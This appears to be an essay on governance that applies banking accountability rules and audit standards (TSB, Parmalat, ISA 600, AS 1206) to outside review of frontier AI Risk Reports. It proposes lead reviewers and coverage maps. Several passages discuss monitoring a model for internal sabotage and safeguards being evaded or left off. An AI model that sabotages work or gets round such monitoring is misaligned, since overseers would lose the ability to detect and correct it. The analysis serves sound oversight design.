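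Some of these weaknesses are fairly easy to fix. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. Executives would then have no incentive to avoid a marginal risk argument, because the board would vote whichever argument they used. This requirement would not create a personal penalty, though. Some bank regulators can fine or ban an individual manager, but penalties under the EU and state AI laws apply to the company.

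### The developers' case for keeping the decision inside

Developers have information that outsiders lack, and they can act on it quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. An outside body would probably have needed longer just to find the right people. However, the access had been open for several weeks before the outside tip.

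A second reason is flexibility. Anthropic found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its systems are safe. Somebody has to judge that argument, and the company's experts know the models best. According to Mowshowitz, when Calvin criticised the looser policy and the separate compliance framework, Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

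Anthropic's broader argument, made in the February report, is that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that other companies can copy and gives its warnings more credibility with policymakers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If an outside body could stop only Anthropic, less careful developers might take the lead and Anthropic would lose some of this influence.

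This is a good argument against restraining one company alone, but a much weaker one against an outside decision-maker with power over all companies. Anthropic largely agrees. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Amodei now proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

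Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations or procedures currently exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them, and that until then it is "grading its own homework".

The executives have sometimes applied strict standards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause himself, and under the company's policy he and the RSO can end it without asking an outside body.

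## Personal accountability rules in banking and what they achieved

In British banking, the executives responsible for safety are accountable to a regulator as well as to their own company. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, every important responsibility at a bank has a named owner, and a regulator can fine that person for neglecting it. The regime began with banks in March 2016, then extended to insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

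Parliament created the regime in response to the financial crisis of 2008. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The bankers' evasion of blame resembles the problem of mutual reliance, except that it arose among colleagues in one firm.

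### How the regime assigns responsibility

The regime covers a bank's top posts, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the board. Some duties come with the post, such as the head of finance's duty to manage the bank's financial resources. The bank must assign each of the other duties, called prescribed responsibilities, to a senior manager, but it can choose which one. These include responsibility for the bank's culture, whistleblowing arrangements and approach to outsourcing.

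Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities listing the duties that person answers for. The bank also draws up a Management Responsibilities Map, which sets out the whole arrangement in one place and must show no gaps. A similar map for Anthropic's security tests would have had to name the person responsible for the check on Irregular's network.

A regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It interviewed about 5% of candidates, and by then it had never formally rejected an application. The PRA considers the process an effective screen, but these figures could mean either that approval is a formality or that firms withdraw weak candidates once they expect a refusal.

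Once in post, senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and within the rules. They must also take reasonable steps when they delegate. A bank can still fail badly without its managers being at fault. To punish a manager, the regulator has to show that the person did less than a competent holder of the post would have done.

The regime also covers staff below the top posts. Banks must certify each year that other staff whose jobs could cause serious harm are fit for those jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone. A firm hiring for a senior or certified post must get references covering the candidate's previous six years.

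### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The retail bank TSB had about 5.2 million customers when it tried to replace its computer systems. It was still renting the old ones from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, when the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015. That December, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm until he joined TSB that October.

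TSB's records left little doubt that Abarca was responsible for the migration. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his responsibilities included designing and managing the whole programme. The bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability. TSB had also divided the duty to follow the PRA's outsourcing rules between two senior managers, making Abarca responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

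He had reasons to doubt that SABIS was ready. TSB had moved some services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed. SABIS also depended on 85 subcontractors, and it acknowledged that TSB might not see enough of the risks they posed. TSB postponed the migration from November 2017 to the following spring, partly at Abarca's urging, but it never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

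On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. Three had done so by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained, but that it felt "comfortable" they would turn up no cause for concern and expected the last subcontractor to confirm too. That confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds platform. All but one of these assurances mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

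On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The next day, the board received a 972-page memo recommending the migration. SABIS's letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers.

TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but platform failures disrupted online, mobile, telephone and branch banking. The trouble affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve. Going back to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible.

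The PRA found that Abarca should have done more checking. He hadn't asked SABIS for an updated letter, although it completed the remaining tests on the day he signed his statement. He also hadn't asked for further formal assurance from the subcontractors, or verified whether SABIS had critically assessed their replies or just collected them. Three replies came within a day of the request, which probably left little time to assess them.

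Abarca had a letter of assurance, contracts that met the outsourcing rules, and regular contact with the supplier, but the PRA still found him at fault. It said the letter was to some extent a statement of "good intention or expectations" rather than of completed work, and concluded that a sound contract does not replace oversight. SABIS's membership of the same group as TSB made no difference. The contract made SABIS responsible to TSB for its subcontractors' work, so TSB could hold SABIS to account afterwards, but it gave TSB no evidence that the platform would work.

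The PRA objected that he had relied on the letter without further investigation or challenge, not that he had relied on it at all. If he had obtained the finished test results and made SABIS show how it had questioned its subcontractors, he would presumably have had a good defence even if the migration had still failed.

The case also shows mutual reliance. The board relied on Abarca, he relied on SABIS, and SABIS relied on its subcontractors. TSB had a risk oversight team, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, and the weakness still went uncaught. Naming an owner did not prevent the failure, but it did let the PRA establish who had been responsible for the missing check.

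The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. The reduced fine was roughly five and a half weeks' pay and came almost five years after the migration. The PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million by a settlement discount.

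### Whether the regime changed behaviour

The evidence is encouraging but weak. For its evaluation, the PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms. Of those that responded, 96% believed the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 94% of the senior managers who answered. In a separate internal survey, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

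In the survey, the PRA asked firms it supervises whether its own rules worked, a difficulty it acknowledged. This is probably a bigger problem than the sample size. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey reached less than 10% of the 1,500 firms concerned, but 120 well-chosen firms can give a fair picture.

An independent survey of bank staff gives some support for the view that the rules helped. In 2016, 58% of respondents to the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. By 2019, 66% agreed. But the survey covered a wider range of staff over those years, and banks had other reasons to improve after the crisis.

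None of these surveys has a comparison group of similar firms outside the regime. The PRA said it couldn't benchmark Britain against other countries because few had several years of experience with such rules. The staggered start could have offered another comparison. If misconduct or operational failures had fallen at banks after 2016, but at other financial firms only after they joined in 2019, the regime would have been a likely cause. Insurers would be a poor control group because similar rules covered their senior staff between 2016 and 2019.

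Enforcement has been slow. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its evaluation in December 2020, when 16 were still open. Most of the cases it had completed by then concerned breaches of older rules. In April 2022, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other individuals, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes on the Abarca case. An open investigation shows only that the regulator had questions, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many managers had done wrong.

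The PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for everyday supervision. After important meetings, its supervisors increasingly write to a bank asking which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. Sam Woods, who ran the PRA, promised in 2018 to ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of its priorities. If this works, problems get fixed without anyone being fined, so counting penalties would underrate the regime. Outsiders would also find this effect very hard to measure.

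The PRA could not show that the regime had led to more or larger cuts to bonuses and other variable pay. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events for which they had cut a responsible person's variable pay, but rules on bonuses predate the regime.

### Complaints about cost, paperwork and blame

Most complaints about cost concern the annual certificates. Firms responding to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) consultation said they had to carry out thousands of assessments every year and that the certificate had become a formality. Some respondents said that certification keeps people below the top level accountable, and that standards might vary without a legal duty, particularly at smaller firms.

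Senior managers have a different reason to produce paperwork, because they may later need to prove that they took reasonable steps. This paperwork can offer little protection, as the TSB case shows. TSB's executives answered a grid of assurance questions, filed their evidence and signed statements of readiness, which were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The bank still lacked a current, tested assurance from its main supplier. However, some firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff and clarified their boards' responsibilities, which suggests that the paperwork is sometimes useful.

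Another worry is that executives will push blame down to middle managers. In the four and a half years to October 2020, firms notified the PRA of conduct breaches by 104 certified staff and 16 senior managers. Certified staff are a much larger group, so one would expect more notifications about them even if firms treated everyone alike. The PRA thought the numbers were modest overall, which may reflect firms' reluctance to report anyone.

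The rules give senior managers little room to shift the blame in this way. Under TSB's responsibilities map, executives remained accountable for their part of the migration even after they delegated it. The PRA faulted Abarca because neither he nor his team had obtained enough assurance. Macfarlanes wondered whether a later case might go further and hold a senior manager liable for subordinates' misconduct.

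The government and the regulators want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. They consulted on the first changes in July 2025 and published final rules in April 2026. These changes were mostly small. For example, the FCA (2026) extended the validity of criminal record checks from three months to six. Larger changes need new legislation, and the bill was introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026).

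On 22 October 2026, the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that these staff were suitable. For some senior posts, a firm would vet the candidate itself and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The FCA estimates the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. A year earlier, the industry had doubted that the government would reach its target, according to TheCityUK's *Our response to the HM Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)* (2025).

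Critics worry more about approval than about the certificates. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that letting firms vet some of their own senior managers could allow unsuitable people in. The FCA concedes that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, but says these managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps. The FCA (2026) already decides 94.7% of applications within two months, so delay is no longer a strong argument for dropping approval. The changes, if adopted, should take effect in the second half of 2027.

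The reforms mostly remove checks on many junior and middle-ranking staff. The named owners, the map and the duty to take reasonable steps would remain, although the Treasury wants the regulators' rulebooks, not legislation, to govern the details of the individual statements.

### What AI would need first

An AI version of the regime could be much smaller. The PRA oversees about 7,850 senior posts, whereas five large developers with ten such posts each would have only 50 in total, so the complaints about mass certification would hardly apply. But the regime would first need three things that British banking already has.

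One is a regulator that approves appointments. Anthropic can appoint its Responsible Scaling Officer without the approval of any AI regulator. An approving body would need the power to refuse a candidate and staff who understand the work well enough to question one. It would also need to see a responsibilities map that covered work done by partners such as Irregular.

The regulator would then need a standard for what counts as reasonable steps. The PRA judged that Abarca had acted outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, a judgment that depends on some agreement about what a competent chief information officer does. It had also published hypothetical examples of conduct for which it might hold executives accountable. One example, failing to monitor a supplier under an outsourcing agreement, is close to what happened at TSB.

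A "reasonable steps" standard would be fairly easy to write for some AI work. It could require the owner to have the network connection tested before each cyber test, and to reassess a partner after an incident before using it again. Reasonable steps for judging whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities would be much harder to define, because specialists still disagree about which evidence is good enough. A regulator would struggle to prove that an officer's judgement on that question was unreasonable, so personal liability would suit containment and security better at first.

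Finally, the penalties would have to reach the individual and be large enough to matter. The existing AI laws penalise only the company, and a fine of 15% of annual income might matter little to a founder with a large shareholding. Losing approval to hold a senior post would be more serious, as would losing shares. Banks must already defer part of their senior staff's bonuses, which lets them withhold the money later, and developers could defer part of an executive's equity in the same way. The PRA took almost five years to penalise Abarca, and a developer could release many generations of models in that time. An AI regulator would therefore also need to ask, as the PRA does, which person will fix a problem while it is still open.

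## One lead reviewer, divided responsibility and coverage maps

British banking rules require each firm to name a responsible person inside the firm. Several organisations may each examine one part of a frontier AI model, and someone still has to be responsible for the whole review. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company owns businesses that other firms audit. One firm signs the opinion on the entire group, and investors need to know whether it takes responsibility for the other firms' work.

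Under international auditing rules, the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. American rules also let the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm, provided that the audit report discloses the division and how much of the company the other firm audited.

### Full responsibility under the international standard

The international rule is *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. ISA 600 calls each business within a group a component, and the firm that audits it a component auditor. One partner at the lead firm can delegate much of the work to component auditors but "remains ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting the standard.

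Before using another firm as a component auditor, the partner must confirm that the firm will follow the independence rules and determine that it has the skill and time for the job. The lead firm must be able to involve itself sufficiently in the component auditor's work, and must ask the component auditor to confirm that it will cooperate. If the partner has serious concerns about any of this, the lead firm must get the evidence without the component auditor.

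The lead firm then supervises the work, paying most attention to the areas of highest risk. The component auditor reports its conclusions, along with any errors, weak controls or suspected fraud. The lead firm decides whether it needs to read the component auditor's working papers and whether more tests are needed.

The lead firm must also check that the combined accounts include every business that belongs in them. It must plan the work on each component to a stricter error limit than the one for the whole group, because errors too small to matter in one subsidiary can add up across twenty.

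The final report must not mention the component auditor unless the law requires it. If the law does, the report must state that the mention does not reduce the lead firm's responsibility.

For all this to work, the client's management must agree to give the lead firm all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to its people. If management's restrictions would leave the lead firm unable to give any opinion, the firm must turn down the job or withdraw. Where the law prevents that, the firm must issue a disclaimer of opinion.

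### Divided responsibility under the American standard

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, issued *AS 1206*, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024 (Center for Audit Quality, 2024). An American lead auditor can still supervise the other firm and take full responsibility. *AS 1206* covers cases in which it does neither, which CPA Practice Advisor says are uncommon.

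The lead auditor must tell the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility. The other firm must state in writing that it is independent and properly licensed, and represent that it followed the PCAOB's standards. If it played a substantial role in the audit, it must also be registered with the PCAOB. The lead auditor must be satisfied that the other firm knows the relevant rules, and make sure someone tests how the subsidiary's figures were combined with the rest. If the lead auditor can't meet these conditions, it must audit the subsidiary itself, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw.

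The published report then names the other firm and gives the size of its part, usually as a share of assets or revenue. A sample report in the PCAOB's *AS 1205 ARM Amendment*, part of the older rules, describes a subsidiary with 20 percent of the group's assets and 22 percent of its revenues. The lead auditor writes that its opinion on those amounts rests "solely on the report of the other auditors". The PCAOB's *AS 1205* described such a reference as an indication of divided responsibility. The reference does not make the opinion a qualified one or mean that something is wrong.

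The international rule gives one firm a strong reason to check the others' work. Under the American rule, readers get an accurate account of who checked what, but the lead auditor may never look at the work behind the other firm's report.

### How a forged letter got through two audits at Parmalat

Two large audit networks checked the accounts of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy in December 2003, days after it admitted that a bank account supposedly holding €3.95 billion did not exist.

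Ferrarini and Giudici (2005), writing in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* while many of the accusations were still before the courts, described how the networks had split the work. Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited the group until 1999, when a nine-year legal limit forced Parmalat to change auditors. Two Grant Thornton partners allegedly knew about the fraud and worried that the new auditor, Deloitte's Italian firm, would discover it. They allegedly suggested putting the fictitious assets into a new Cayman Islands company called Bonlat, which Grant Thornton would keep auditing. *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (Kaplan, 2009), an American judge's ruling in a case brought by investors, outlined much the same allegations.

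Parmalat moved about €1.5 billion of non-existent assets into Bonlat as soon as it created the company, according to the *First Amended Complaint* that the American securities regulator, the SEC, filed in 2004. Deloitte was responsible for the group's accounts, but it relied on Grant Thornton for Bonlat, which supposedly held most of the cash. The €3.95 billion equalled roughly two-fifths of the assets that Parmalat reported for the whole group at the end of 2002.

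An auditor normally checks a bank balance by asking the bank to confirm it. The PCAOB's *Statement on Consideration of Concept Release on Possible Revisions to the Standard* on confirmations explains that the bank's reply is strong evidence because it comes directly from an independent outside source. Grant Thornton had a document dated 6 March 2003 that appeared to confirm Bonlat's balances at Bank of America, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*, but the document was forged. The SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A* alleges that Bonlat's auditors certified its 2002 accounts on the basis of the false confirmation, and the invented money then passed into the group's accounts.

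It is less clear how the forgery reached the auditors. Investors alleged that Grant Thornton had failed at least eight times to send confirmation requests to third parties when auditing Parmalat's subsidiaries, according to The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm*. If the client can interfere with the exchange between the auditor and the bank, a confirmation is little more reliable than the client's own word.

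Ferrarini and Giudici thought Deloitte had clearly never asked Grant Thornton how it had checked the cash. Asking would have taken little effort. When the Italian regulator finally had Grant Thornton look into the account, the firm wrote to Bank of America, which replied that it had no such account.

There had been other reasons for doubt. An analyst at Merrill Lynch asked in December 2002 why Parmalat kept borrowing when its cash pile was growing. Deloitte's Luxembourg firm reportedly wrote in three audit reports that directors had not given it enough evidence for the value of stakes in two other Parmalat companies. Deloitte did raise a concern about the group accounts in 2003, saying it could not vouch for the value of an investment fund that Parmalat had recorded at €497 million.

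A lead auditor who followed ISA 600 would probably have caught the fraud. A Cayman company with two-fifths of the group's assets is an obvious area of high risk, so the lead firm would have had to look closely at how the component auditor tested the cash. AS 1206 would have been less effective. Investors would have learned that a huge part of the balance sheet rested on another firm's report, and some might have sold their bonds, but Grant Thornton could have supplied all the required written statements without anyone having to ask about the letter.

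Deloitte already had a duty to check, though. Ferrarini and Giudici note that Italian auditing standards were largely the same as the international ones. In October 1999, a Milan court held Price Waterhouse liable as lead auditor of another collapsed group, Ferruzzi, because it should have examined the other auditor's procedures and documents. Ferrarini and Giudici blame weak enforcement, having found only six reported Italian cases on auditors' liability. A rule that makes one reviewer responsible for the rest won't achieve much unless someone can penalise a lead reviewer who doesn't check.

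### Who judges a whole Risk Report

Anthropic's policy allows a similar split, because each section of a Risk Report only has to go to one outside reviewer. Anthropic expects outside commentary to cover the overall level of risk, but its policy doesn't assign that judgement to anyone when each reviewer has seen only part of the report. Reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks, all of which they could do one section at a time.

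The only people who must judge the whole report are therefore those at Anthropic who write and approve it.

An outside lead reviewer could take on the two duties that ISA 600 attaches to the group as a whole. The first is to check that nothing is missing. A reviewer with that duty would have had good reason to ask for a list of every place where Anthropic's models ran, and might have noticed that the February 2026 report left out the contractor platforms.

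The second duty is to check how the parts fit together. Suppose one reviewer accepts the risk of sabotage by a model because the company's monitoring would catch it, while another accepts gaps in the monitoring because the model seems unlikely to attempt sabotage. Each conclusion is reasonable if the other reviewer is right, but neither reviewer has established that the company is safe, and someone has to read both sections to notice this.

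A lead reviewer should also decide who reviews each section. Parmalat's old auditor kept auditing the one company that most needed a new auditor, and insiders allegedly arranged this. There is no sign that Anthropic has steered a difficult section towards a lenient reviewer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But the policy lets Anthropic divide the sections among them, and doesn't say that the Trust must approve the division.

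AS 1206 is closer to what happens now, since evaluators such as METR publish their own findings and the developer refers to them. But its conditions would be hard to meet. AI evaluators have no common standard, and no regulator keeps a register of them. They also have no measure like share of total assets to show how much each reviewer covered. The number of tests would be a poor substitute, because one good experiment on sabotage may be worth more than a hundred benchmark scores. A table of who examined which risk would show coverage better.

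### How a coverage map works

A coverage map is a table with a row for each risk and a column for each reviewer. Each cell shows whether the reviewer tested for the risk, relied on someone else's evidence or did not examine the risk. Internal auditors use a similar tool, often called an assurance map. Both differ from a bank's responsibilities map, which shows who manages each part of the business rather than who has checked it.

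Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board, and they check whether its controls and risk management are effective. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could use them. The auditors would start from a list of everything in the organisation that they could examine, which the profession calls the audit universe. They would rank the items by risk and ask the board to approve a plan.

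Gomez and colleagues divide the audit work at an AI developer into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether filters block harmful answers. The system level includes access controls, logging and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). At the governance level, auditors would look at the board, the safety committees and the people who can stop a release.

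Outside reviews of AI developers mostly concern narrow technical questions, such as METR's tests of dangerous abilities or Irregular's tests of hacking. Developers also obtain security certificates. But there is little evidence that outsiders check company-wide governance or whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and models that a company uses internally before release mostly receive no outside review. A coverage map whose rows list only model-level risks could look nearly full while missing these gaps.

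The map below describes an imaginary release and uses invented names. All three reviewers are outside the developer. A row counts as empty if no reviewer has tested the risk, even if some have read about it.

| Risk | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Testing institute | Owner of an empty row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps someone make a biological weapon | Not examined | Relied on the developer's evidence | Tested | – |
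| Model helps someone attack computer networks | Tested | Not examined | Tested | – |
| Model sabotages work inside the company | Relied on the developer's evidence | Tested | Not examined | – |
| Model automates AI research | Relied on the developer's evidence | Relied on the developer's evidence | Not examined | Priya Nair, head of evaluations |
| Safety filters are off on some platforms | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Tomas Berg, head of security |

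Together, the three organisations tested only three of the five risks, and only four of the fifteen cells are marked "tested". The developer could still truthfully announce that three independent organisations had reviewed this release.

The row on automated research is the more misleading of the two empty rows. Two evaluators have given a view on it, but both depend on the same material from the developer. If they agree, readers may wrongly think that each has confirmed the other. The row would also satisfy a rule that every section must reach at least one reviewer, because both evaluators read the section.

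The row on filters is easier to understand, since no reviewer examined them. Berg has to arrange a test, or record before the release why the company is going ahead without one. Nair has the same choice about automated research. The map also shows that two reviewers tested hacking, so the lead reviewer might ask one of them to spend some of that time on the filters instead. Having both test hacking could still be worthwhile if that risk is much larger than the others.

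The map can only show gaps in the rows it includes. A map based on Anthropic's February report would have had no row for the contractor platforms. The rows should come from a separate list, such as an inventory of every place where the company's models run and every group of people with access. Internal auditors are well placed to make this inventory because they are used to such tedious work and their role is supposed to give them unrestricted access to the company's information.

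Internal auditors are still the company's employees, unless it hires an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal chief auditor could work with outside specialists, which would add some independence while letting the company control access to its most sensitive information. They also cite Schuett's earlier warning that auditors might struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. I think internal auditors would be well suited to maintaining the map, but they shouldn't judge alone whether a release is safe.

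### Problems with lead reviewers and coverage maps

Putting one reviewer in charge makes that reviewer's mistakes more damaging. If the lead misunderstands how a model could cause harm, it may assign the wrong tests to everyone else, and their results will all seem to support the lead's view. Reviewers working separately might have made different mistakes. The lead could also dismiss a colleague who is right.

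Applying the ban on naming component auditors to AI reviews would make this worse. Investors may be content with a single opinion on a set of accounts, because auditors broadly agree on what correct accounts look like. AI evaluators disagree about which evidence is good enough, and METR's criticism of the February Risk Report was useful because readers could see it. AI developers should therefore require the lead reviewer to check the others' work, as a lead auditor must, but let every reviewer publish its own conclusions, including any disagreement with the lead.

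Access is a harder problem. Under ISA 600, the lead firm should be able to see all relevant information and speak to anyone it needs to. METR had only ten business days to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. It has wider access for its investigation of the security-test incidents, but that is a much narrower job than judging all the risks of a company's models. An evaluator with only ten business days' access couldn't do the work needed to take full responsibility for a Risk Report.

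Government secrecy could limit even an evaluator with full access to the developer. A testing institute may have classified evidence about biological weapons that it can't show to a private organisation. In that case the American approach makes more sense. The lead reviewer could take responsibility for the work it can check, and state that its conclusion on biological weapons rests solely on the institute's report.

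The map's weakness is that it records whether something was tested, but not how well. A test that took an afternoon gets the same mark as one that took two months. A coverage map of Parmalat's accounts would have shown Bonlat's cash as covered, because Grant Thornton tested it and Deloitte relied on the result, even though the money was missing.

Each cell would be more useful if it also stated how long the test took, what access the reviewer had and which version of the model they tested. The date is important too. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model to go out of date quickly, as its design changes and people find new ways around its safeguards, while assurance about governance lasts longer. They cite figures from 2024 that put major model releases about 110 days apart. At that pace, a yearly test would miss two out of three releases.

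More detail also means more paperwork, which may not prevent failure. TSB's executives had a full grid of assurance questions before their migration failed. It would be sensible to start with the empty rows and the most dangerous risks, where a wrong mark would do the most harm.

A coverage map could encourage reviewers to rely on one another's work, because it shows each of them what the others have already tested. To reduce this risk, the lead reviewer could use a first version of the map to assign the work, withhold each reviewer's results from the others until they have finished their own tests, and then publish a second version that shows what each reviewer actually did.

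## Scope limitations, qualified opinions and disclaimers in financial audit

A coverage map can show that nobody tested a risk, but readers still have to work out how much the gap matters. Financial auditors must make that judgement themselves. When they can't get evidence they need, which they call a scope limitation, they must decide how badly wrong the accounts could be as a result and word their opinion to match.

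The rules are in ISA 705, which has applied internationally since December 2016. National regulators publish their own editions. IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* reproduces the international text for South Africa, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the latest Irish edition, keeps essentially the same rules.

### Two questions that decide the opinion

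An auditor who finds no serious problem gives a clean opinion, which the standard calls unmodified. Otherwise the auditor asks two questions. Are the accounts wrong, or is evidence missing, so that they might be wrong? And is the effect pervasive? The answers determine the opinion:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
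| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An error is material if it could reasonably change a decision that someone makes using the accounts, such as whether to buy shares or lend money. Size matters most, but a fairly small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

Under the standard, an effect is pervasive if it meets any of three conditions: it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, it is confined to particular items that make up, or could make up, a substantial proportion of the accounts, or it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts. The standard sets no percentage for "substantial" and leaves the decision to the auditor's judgement. In one of its sample disclaimers, a group's auditor could not reach the managers or auditors of a joint venture worth over 90% of the group's net assets, but most real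 cases will be less clear-cut.

A qualified opinion can therefore mean that the auditor found an error or couldn't get enough evidence, and only the wording shows which. The auditor writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects" of the matter if there is a known error, and "except for the possible effects" if evidence is missing. Under the standard, auditors may not write "subject to" instead because it is too weak.

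Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, American auditors who qualify an opinion because of a scope limitation must word the exception to refer to the possible effects on the accounts, not to the restriction on their work. This is sensible because a reader who learns only that the auditor missed a stock count may not realise that the profit figure is also doubtful.

Skipping a procedure doesn't count as a scope limitation if the auditor can get sufficient evidence another way. But in extremely rare cases, an auditor can have sufficient evidence about each of several uncertainties and still have to disclaim an opinion, because nobody can tell how the uncertainties would interact. A lead reviewer of a Risk Report could face the same difficulty.

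### Uncounted stock at 15% and 70% of total assets

Suppose a company reports total assets of £100 million and a profit before tax of £10 million. Its auditor treats any error above £500,000 as material. The auditor was appointed after the end of the year, so it missed the stock count, and it can't work out from the company's poor records what was in the warehouse. If the company has overstated its closing stock, it has understated the cost of the goods it sold and overstated its profit by the same amount.

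| | Stock of £15 million | Stock of £70 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total assets | 15% | 70% |
| Error in the stock figure that would be material | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| True profit if the stock figure is 10% too high | £8.5 million | £3 million |
| Likely opinion | Qualified | Disclaimer |
| How the report begins | "We have audited" | "We were engaged to audit" |
| Conclusion | The accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter | "We do not express an opinion" |

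At 15%, a plausible error could easily be material, but most of the balance sheet doesn't depend on the stock. *Limitation on the Scope of the Audit* (2021), a guide from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, illustrates a qualified opinion with a similar case. The auditor explains that they were appointed too late to observe the stock count, gives the amount of stock involved, and states that they could not determine whether the figure needed adjusting.

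At 70%, the problem still concerns one item, but that item is most of the company. The auditor can no longer give a useful opinion on the rest, and has to state that there wasn't enough evidence for any opinion. The change from "audited" to "engaged to audit" matters because the company could otherwise truthfully say that an auditor had audited its accounts. An older American standard from the PCAOB has a sample disclaimer with the same opening, for a company that did not count its inventory.

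Both results depend on more than the percentage. If the first company had made a profit of only £1 million, a 10% overstatement of its stock could hide a loss. An auditor might then reasonably judge the effect pervasive, even though the stock was still 15% of total assets.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't also give a clean opinion on the cash balance in the same report. The auditor must usually also leave out the section on key audit matters, where auditors discuss the most important parts of their work, because it could make the other figures seem more reliable than they are. But the auditor must still describe any other problem that would have required a modified opinion, so a company can't use a disclaimer about one matter to hide a known error in another.

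The missed count can also lead to qualified opinions three years running, even if the company lets its auditor attend every later count. ICAEW explains that one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the second year's cost of sales is uncertain too. In the third year, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion again because the second year's figures appear in the report for comparison.

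### When management imposes the limit

A scope limitation may arise from events outside the company's control, such as the destruction of its records, or from the timing of the work, as in the example. Management may also impose one. The same table applies in each case, but a refusal by management is more suspicious and may require the auditor to reconsider the risk of fraud and whether to keep the client.

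Suppose the managers of the same company refuse to let the auditor into the warehouse. The auditor then goes through these steps:

1. The auditor asks management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board, unless all the directors also manage the company, and looks for other evidence. The auditor might count the stock at a later date and work backwards through deliveries and sales.
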